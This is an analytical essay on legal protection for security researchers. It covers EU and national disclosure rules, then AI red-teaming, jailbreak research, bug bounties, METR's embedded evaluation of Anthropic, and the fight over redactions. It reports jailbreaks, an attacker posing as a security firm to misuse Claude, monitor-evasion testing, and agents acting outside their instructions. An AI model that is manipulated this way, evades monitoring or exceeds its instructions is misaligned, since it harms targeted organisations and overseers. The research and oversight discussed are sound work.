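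The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software or connect to a network. Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The annex quoted in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) policy* will also require them to "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated disclosure. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier model of patching, the Act raises the vendor's share of customers' losses.

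According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, most of these duties apply from December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and usually to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that is now running (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

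Researchers and security companies had criticised an earlier draft. ITPro's *New EU vulnerability disclosure rules deemed an "unnecessary risk"* quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, who warned of a "chilling effect" on good-faith research. The critics also thought the deadlines left too little time to verify and patch a flaw before telling others about it.

The final Act addresses some of these objections. Its preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing from mandatory reporting, and a national team may delay sharing a notification while coordinated disclosure is under way. But a manufacturer doesn't have to tell the authorities about a privately reported flaw that nobody has exploited, so the new reporting duty does little for a researcher whom the manufacturer ignores. The preamble also encourages member states not to prosecute researchers and to exempt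 them from civil liability, but it doesn't require either.

### National safe harbors

Belgium passed a broad safe harbor for security researchers in 2023. They may test an organisation's systems without asking, provided they mean no harm, do no more than necessary and report what they find to both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. Under a revised version from 2024, they must send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. They can't publish without the centre's agreement. Researchers therefore gain legal protection but can no longer set a publication deadline on their own, and such a deadline often makes a slow vendor act. This is still better than a vendor's non-disclosure agreement, because a public body decides whether they can publish and has less reason than the vendor to hide the flaw.

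Portugal's exemption came into force in April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* lists the conditions. Researchers must report immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, avoid phishing, stolen passwords and malware, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay.

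The condition about money would clearly exclude MedSec, which shared in the profits from short-selling St. Jude's stock. It might also cause trouble for people like the students in Malta, who had asked about a bounty, because an owner that mistakes such a question for extortion could also wrongly conclude that the exemption doesn't apply.

In January 2024 a court in Germany, which had no safe harbour for security researchers, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password left readable in a company's software to look into a database that exposed customers' data. The justice ministry proposed a safe harbour that November, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could consider it. In Britain, where the law on unauthorised access dates from 1990, the security minister said in December 2025 that the government was working on a legal defence for researchers. In *A Safer Future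 for Security Research*, HackerOne welcomed the British and Portuguese moves as steps towards reducing legal risk, although the company earns its income from this kind of research.

China's 2021 rules also send reports to the state, but for a different purpose. Companies must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Researchers generally can't publish before a fix exists, and they can't give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in the open-source program Log4j in late 2021, Alibaba told its maintainers, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud company for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

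Microsoft said in 2022 that the rules might let the Chinese government stockpile flaws for attacks, and it linked the rules to a rise in the use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based in China. This is another before-and-after comparison, and it is weak evidence because those hackers may have been improving anyway. But it is a good reason to ask what an agency will do with the reports it receives. The Belgian centre's job is to get flaws fixed, but a state that also attacks other countries' computers can use unfixed flaws to do so.

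### Whether threats became rarer

The 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues preceded the main American changes, and the 2026 survey by Doe and Whittaker followed them. The higher rate of threats in 2026 doesn't show that the reforms failed, because the researchers recruited participants differently and many of the threats reported in 2026 may have come before *Van Buren*.

The 2026 answers suggest a limit to what the federal reforms could have achieved, since few of the people who had received legal threats mentioned a federal investigation. The Justice Department's policy doesn't stop a company from sending an informal warning or a lawyer's letter, and Microsoft's warning about law enforcement in May 2026 came four years after the policy. A lawyer can now answer a claim of federal crime by pointing to *Van Buren* and the charging policy, which may have made letters less frightening,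 though nobody seems to have measured this.

Contracts were the more common worry among the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed, and they are a larger gap because the American reforms barely affect them. The copyright exemption helps someone who owns the device, but it gives nobody a right to use an online service.

The European reforms could support a much better test, because countries have adopted them at different times. Someone could survey researchers in Belgium, Portugal and a few countries without a safe harbor every year, asking how many flaws they reported in the past 12 months and how many of those reports led to a threat. If threats fell in Portugal after April 2026 but not elsewhere, that would be reasonably strong evidence that the law caused the drop.

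## AI developers and researchers who test without an invitation

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The developer then sees dangerous requests, can't easily tell why they were made, and may close the researcher's account.

### Why a test looks like abuse

Users of commercial models accept both the terms of service, which are the contract, and a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the usage policy also breaks the contract, so the developer may close the account or take legal action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists weapons development, illicit activity and "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" among the uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI enforces its rules partly through automated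 detection and can revoke a user's access.

A careful test can look worse than a careless one because it requires more dangerous requests. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 1,000 requests. A common rule of thumb is that if n trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. The researcher therefore needs to send about 3,000 dangerous requests with no failures, while a careless tester might send five.

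Reid Southen, a film artist, lost access to Midjourney after showing that the image generator could produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney also banned two more accounts that Southen opened to finish the work and kept the subscription fees. It changed its terms to threaten penalties, including legal action, against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Midjourney could hardly tell from the images alone whether a user was documenting infringement or committing it.

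Suspensions can also shrink a study. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards), reported that the Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts on its chatbot, so the researchers ran only a small experiment on it. But they reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and the Copyright Office found many other studies that had gone equally smoothly.

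Longpre and colleagues report account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect the researchers, and add that OpenAI's enforcement is often lax. Their evidence comes largely from conversations among people who had chosen to do this work (Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors). It shows that suspensions happen but not how often, and it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

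The risk also influences which models researchers study. Many prefer models such as Meta's Llama 2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded. Researchers can run these models on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. The models that are safest for researchers to test may therefore get more outside scrutiny than the ones that most need it.

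Closing a researcher's account costs a developer less than suing and leaves no court record, which may be why no frontier developer is publicly known to have sued a researcher for testing its model. Because developers can close accounts instead, the absence of AI tests from registers of legal threats is only weak evidence that they tolerate such testing.

### What researchers asked for in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that only three had an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their rules. Several companies promised not to punish security research, but mostly for research on traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher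 was acting in good faith. In a shorter post with the same title, Longpre and colleagues describe Cohere as a partial exception because it allowed adversarial attacks on its model if researchers disclosed the results properly, though it made no explicit legal promise.

The paper proposed two commitments for developers. The first was a legal safe harbor. A developer would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect others' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

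The second commitment was what Longpre and colleagues call a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. Developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testing, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts they had closed by mistake. They would also promise not to block research merely because it was against their interests. This commitment would probably have made more practical difference than a promise not to sue, which does little for a researcher who can no longer reach the model.

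Before Longpre and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a real concession, though the researchers thought the scope of the new wording was still unclear.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting the proposal. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet had comprehensive protections. Many of these developers had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers any concrete protection.

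### Why developers hesitate

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor wouldn't help abusers, since people would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine what someone did. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide within hours or days whether to keep answering someone who asks about nerve agents.

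Some abusers claim to be researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, partly by telling the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. They made this false claim to the model, not to Anthropic's staff, but it is evidently easy to make.

If a developer spares anyone who claims to be doing research, liars can outnumber real researchers even when only a small share of users lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's software flags 10,050 accounts for dangerous requests, and 50 of them belong to genuine researchers. If all 50 researchers and one in 20 of the other users make the claim, the developer spares 50 researchers and 500 people who lied.

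Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers. Each organisation would have its own traceable access and would answer for any misuse. This would solve much of the problem, but it could exclude researchers without an institution. Independent researchers were far less successful than professors in getting manufacturers' permission to test their products. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also choose only friendly partners. They had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI already improved a researcher's chances of getting access.

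Developers also worry about what researchers publish. *Do Anything Now* collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord over about a year. Installing a patch usually fixes an ordinary software flaw, but a variation of a jailbreak may still work after the developer blocks the original wording, so the problem can outlast a 90-day embargo.

This is a good reason to withhold working prompts, but a much weaker reason to forbid the research. Most of the prompts in that collection came from hobbyists, who would have kept sharing them whatever academics did. Researchers can also limit the harm. Some of the studies the Copyright Office reviewed left out the model's dangerous answers, shortened them or printed only a few examples.

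### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI models from section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks. HackerOne and two policy groups wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too, and called the broader category "AI trustworthiness research". Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported them. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

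The opponents were mostly trade groups for app makers and for film, music, games and news companies, along with the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They thought the proposal was far too broad. Manufacturers were putting AI into disc players, for example, so an exemption for "AI systems" might let people break the copy protection on films. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

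The Office refused in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but it concluded that section 1201 wasn't what stood in the way. It considered three obstacles:

- **Accounts.** Most courts that have considered the question say that logging in with valid details isn't circumvention, even if the user is breaking the terms of service.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down is complying with the limit, not breaking a lock.
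- **Safeguards in the model.** A jailbreak is still just a prompt, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system handles it differently from any other prompt.

The Office decided that the researchers' real difficulty was that the developer controlled the service and could remove them. An exemption wouldn't change that, it reasoned, and might do harm by implying that research without one was illegal. Supporters had cited Longpre and colleagues' paper as evidence of a chilling effect, but the Office pointed out that the paper contained no specific example of a project that section 1201 had stopped.

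NTIA, which advises the Office on these exemptions, had asked it either to grant this one or to say clearly that the law did not cover the researchers' methods (NTIA, 2024). The Office largely took the second option. The two agencies disagreed about whether getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions could count as circumvention, as NTIA thought it could.

The refusal was therefore better news for researchers than it sounded. An official told IPWatchdog that the Copyright Office was not judging the policy behind the research. A researcher who gets a threatening letter about section 1201 can now quote the Office's reasoning, though courts don't have to follow it. But the ruling confirmed that copyright reform can't protect researchers' accounts, and the Office suggested that Congress might want to act instead.

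### An accusation of hacking and a warning about hidden reasoning

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. As evidence, it showed that ChatGPT could reproduce long passages from them. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI said this took tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

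Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's hacking allegation against the Times as a sign of the legal danger to researchers. It does show how a developer may describe unwelcome testing, but the Times was already suing OpenAI, and a defendant can be expected to attack the evidence against it. OpenAI had a fair point that results that take thousands of attempts don't represent ordinary use. The Copyright Office called the allegation vague, and OpenAI did not sue the Times for hacking. Its arguments for dismissing parts of the case mostly concerned other matters, such as time limits.

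The warnings OpenAI sent in September 2024 are closer to what uninvited researchers usually experience. The company had just released o1, a model that works through a problem in text before answering, and it showed users only a summary of that text. OpenAI emailed some people who tried to see the full text, telling them to stop or lose access to the model. One was Marco Figueroa, who ran a bug bounty programme for AI at Mozilla and complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing.

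OpenAI had said it wanted to monitor the model's unedited thinking for signs of misbehaviour, which meant not training that text to be presentable, and it hid the reasoning because it didn't want to show users the unpolished result. It also acknowledged a commercial motive, since competitors could use the text to train their own models. Monitoring is a serious safety reason, but outside researchers wanted to read the reasoning for much the same purpose, and the warnings left them dependent on OpenAI's account of it.

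### What developers now pay for

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. The program accepts reports of attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent, for instance to leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts cases where a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning. Users who looked for that information in 2024 risked losing their access, but researchers who find it now may get a reward. The change is welcome, though the bounty rewards researchers only for helping OpenAI keep its models' reasoning secret and doesn't cover studying that reasoning.

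Jailbreaks are outside the programme's normal scope, and OpenAI's policy for cataloguing security flaws excludes them too. OpenAI asks people to report them through separate channels, though it may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. One good reason for the exclusion is that almost anyone can make a chatbot say something rude, and a bounty for that would attract the kind of flood of reports that led curl's maintainer to stop paying for them. But many of the most important questions about a model's safety concern what it will do once someone gets past its safeguards.

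OpenAI handles the serious cases through private campaigns that researchers apply to join. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent past its biological safeguards on a whole set of questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can test the most dangerous behaviour with permission this way, but they give up the freedom to publish their results as they choose.

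Anthropic has sometimes been more open about jailbreaks. In February 2025 it let anyone attack a new safeguard for about a week, and it paid a total of $55,000 to four people who got through every level. Its standing rules for security research are stricter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw and may not disclose it without "notice" from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

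The rule about minimal proof fits safety research badly. One dangerous answer shows that a model can fail, but measuring how often it fails takes many more requests. The rule makes sense for databases, where one leaked record is enough to prove a flaw and leaking a thousand would harm a thousand people.

Google opened a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 and likewise left out jailbreaks. The industry has no common standard. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that they varied a great deal in how strict and specific they were. The terms created complications for social scientists and psychologists as well as for security researchers. Someone who wants to run the same test on all five companies' models has to comply with five contracts, any of which may change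 during the study.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company publish flaws it finds in other companies' software if the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action. OpenAI allows less freedom to researchers who report flaws to it, and uninvited researchers could reasonably ask for the same right.

### A safe harbor that companies can adopt

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research. HackerOne (2026) says companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party sues them. This comes close to the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues wanted. The announcement doesn't mention appeals or restoring closed accounts.

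HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how its policy against charging good-faith security researchers applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It protects people looking for security flaws, and a model's discrimination against some job applicants may not count as one.

A company can only give permission to test systems it owns or controls. If a bank adopts the safe harbor for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher who tests the chatbot may still lose their account with the model's developer.

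Adoption is also voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in promoting it. Its announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the new terms. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

### Flaws that several models share

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI when one developer is clearly responsible. In 2023 a group that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found that ChatGPT could reveal some of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the same model may be used in thousands of products, so the researcher has to work out whom to tell. CERT/CC faced a similar problem when it found a weakness in nearly every classifier and there was no obvious party to fix it.

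In 2025 Longpre, many of the same colleagues and specialists in software security addressed this in a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard flaw report that would record which system the researcher had tested, what happened and how to reproduce it. A developer can't do much with a screenshot of an alarming answer, particularly after updating the model. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that covered safety as well as security and included a safe harbor.

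Their third proposal was a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer and product maker it might affect. CERT/CC plays a similar role for ordinary software. Researchers could also send a report to the AI centre without first working out which companies were affected.

The centre would have to handle attack methods that no developer can completely block, and each additional company it told would make a leak more likely. The companies are also direct competitors, so one that had already protected its own model might welcome the flaw's publication while a slower rival was still vulnerable.

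## AI developers and the evaluators they invite

An uninvited researcher can lose access to a model in the middle of a study. Invited evaluators are less likely to, but their contracts usually give the developer some say over what the public learns. Since 2023 these evaluators have seen much more of what happens inside the companies, though their freedom to publish it has grown more slowly.

### From finished models to company laptops

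METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began as ARC Evals, which tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC Evals couldn't retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and never had the final version. Such tests can find some of a model's abilities, but they don't cover how the company trained the model or what its own staff use it for. In January 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, METR argued that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage the risks, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it. For example, the developer may already be using it to write its own software.

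For its report on GPT-5 that August, METR had some information about the model's development as well as the model itself. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the published version left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected the conclusions.

In October 2025 METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The following March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several new weaknesses. Two people from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. These exercises were similar to ordinary red-teaming,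 but outsiders could not have attempted them without an invitation.

SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic could still have vetoed or cut the review.

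### The terms of METR's pilot

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start operating outside their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

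A reader of such a statement can't see the cuts but learns that the evaluator considers them harmless. The developer can keep its secrets, while the evaluator can still object by withholding the statement, which METR could hardly have made if a company had removed the main evidence. The reader still has to trust METR's judgement of what was important. The statement also covers only what METR saw, so a company could have avoided redacting a document by withholding it from the start.

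### The promises of September

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that by the autumn of 2026, incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions were coming to light every week or two. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

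Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also welcomed evaluators into the company (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Amodei's promise was narrower than it may have sounded, because a company can let evaluators publish every key finding and still remove the supporting evidence.

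Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down an audit.

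METR's published work doesn't read like the work of a captured reviewer. In May, for example, METR (2026) called the evidence in part of an Anthropic risk report inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion. The point about authority is harder to answer. Supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR can only publish its opinion or leave.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out their conditions for such arrangements in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says evaluators should keep full editorial control and do no other significant business with the companies they examine. It asks each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or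 with its staff. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and that they be able to speak to staff one to one and take concerns straight to the board. Finally, it calls for protection against lawsuits and loss of funding when their conclusions are unflattering.

Many of the signatories run organisations that do this kind of work, so they would gain if developers bought or allowed more of it. But they accepted that a company could remove information to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, as long as the process had a time limit. Anthropic later cut most of METR's best evidence to protect commercially valuable confidential information, and it could plausibly have defended those cuts under the letter's wording. The letter has no rule for cases where the same fact is both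 a trade secret and the main evidence of a danger.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic announced an embedded evaluator on the day of the letter. It chose the consulting company Accenture and its specialist AI business, Faculty, and agreed to pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that money from a pooled fund or from government would be better. Neither source exists yet.

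The partnership also covers building both companies' evaluation capabilities, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. That may be more shared business than the letter's signatories would accept. Accenture won't necessarily be lenient with Anthropic, since it has many other clients and can survive losing one. But an unfavourable report would risk a partnership worth far more than an evaluator's fee.

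METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is also discussing a trial in which METR and other non-profit evaluators would pay for part of the embedded work themselves.

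Outside funding removes one source of pressure on evaluators, but they still need access, which only the developer can provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in the company's offices, on its laptops and with its permission does depend on it operationally, even with outside funding.

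The developer's choice of evaluator can also distort the results even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose five evaluators examine the same system and estimate the chance of a serious accident at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, an average of 3 per cent. If the developer keeps inviting back the evaluator whose report it found most reasonable, the public may hear only the estimate of 1 per cent. This is a good reason to admit several evaluators and to let someone other than the developer choose at least one of them. The Post Office, by contrast, had been free both to choose Second Sight and to dismiss it.

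### The argument over publication

Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two anonymous sources who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One source said the talks had covered having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

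Having a colleague sit in on conversations with employees and barring evaluators from working at two companies would both reduce leaks, but they would also make the evaluation worse. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about their managers in front of a colleague, which is why the letter asked for candid conversations. Evaluators barred from working at two companies would find it harder to notice that one was much more careless than the other. METR's pilot examined four developers in a single month.

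The positions changed during the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Reuters hadn't yet published its story, so the story can't have caused the change, though the companies may have known it was coming.

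Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

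These replies don't really contradict the two sources. If the company decides which details are confidential, a right to remove them can amount to strict control. Anthropic's description of its earlier work also fits its practice better than its contracts, because it had held a veto over SecureBio's review and at least one of METR's. The unnamed sources may have had an interest too, since publicity could help the evaluators get better terms. Stan mentions that Reuters had seen one contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is right, some developers had already accepted much looser terms than those under discussion.

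### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Other METR employees can't see what the six see, and the six work under an enforceable contract.

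The announcement sorted evaluators into three levels, which 春夏冬 sets out:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Anthropic must approve the report |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require cuts in agreed categories |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | As at level 2 |

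METR is the only evaluator at the third level. All the others are still at an early stage, with less access and fewer rights to publish.

Anthropic withholds some information even from METR, including customers' data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and the architecture of its models (how the company builds the networks). It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak of such details would be especially damaging, and they seldom matter to a risk assessment. When they do matter, Anthropic will share them if someone inside the company explicitly approves. This rule is sensible for most purposes, but it lets the people who want to protect the information decide whether it matters.

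Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require METR to remove information in the agreed categories, and it has the final word on whether something belongs in one. METR may then say publicly that Anthropic made cuts and whether it thinks they were justified, as long as this doesn't reveal what Anthropic cut. METR may also say how much access it really had. An evaluator who believes a company is abusing its right to redact can therefore warn the public but can't prove the abuse.

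Five days later, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had commissioned it before the announcement, so the old terms applied, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR said their exchanges before publication had led only to small wording changes and improvements to its experiments, and had not changed its conclusions. Even an unused veto can make an author cautious, but METR's conclusions were critical enough that this doesn't seem to have happened much.

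### The November assessment

In its largest published study of a single developer, which appeared on 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The answer matters to everyone, not just Anthropic's customers, because if AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. That is about 28 person-weeks, more than twice the time Halderman and Springall spent on one of Georgia's voting machines. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

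They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple was near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Much of the public case rests on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Anthropic's version of this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A year of progress now would equal about 13 months at the old pace at the low end of that range, which would be a minor change, and almost three years at the high end. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because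 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

A reader with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that much had changed. METR found other evidence more convincing, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions.

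Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only agreed categories. METR applied the same terms to a companion piece, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The October terms might not have changed the result, however, because they still let Anthropic remove confidential intellectual property and decide what that includes.

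METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It used this right fully, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss and warning that some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had cut the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might keep research from accelerating further. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

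This restriction on publication was unusual. Institutions normally restrict findings they dispute, as NXP, Volkswagen and Sequoia tried to do, but Anthropic invited this study, gave METR extraordinary access and broadly agreed with the result. The purpose therefore can't have been to hide an embarrassing conclusion. The conclusion isn't clearly embarrassing anyway. It is alarming about risk, but investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before, and Reuters notes that the leading AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market flotations. People who doubt the acceleration and people who fear it have equal reason to want the missing evidence.

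### A committee asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that the information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

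White also conceded the main objection in the letter, writing that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Few of the institutions that restricted a critic's work have admitted this drawback so directly.

Still, the refusal is broader than the stated reason requires. Publishing the evidence would reveal it to every competitor, but showing it privately to a few MPs would not. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and MPs aren't specialists in training AI models. Anthropic could have addressed both concerns by letting a technical adviser to the committee read the report on its premises, but White's letter offers no such arrangement. It mentions Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute, a British government body with the necessary expertise, but doesn't say whether the institute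 has seen the evidence.

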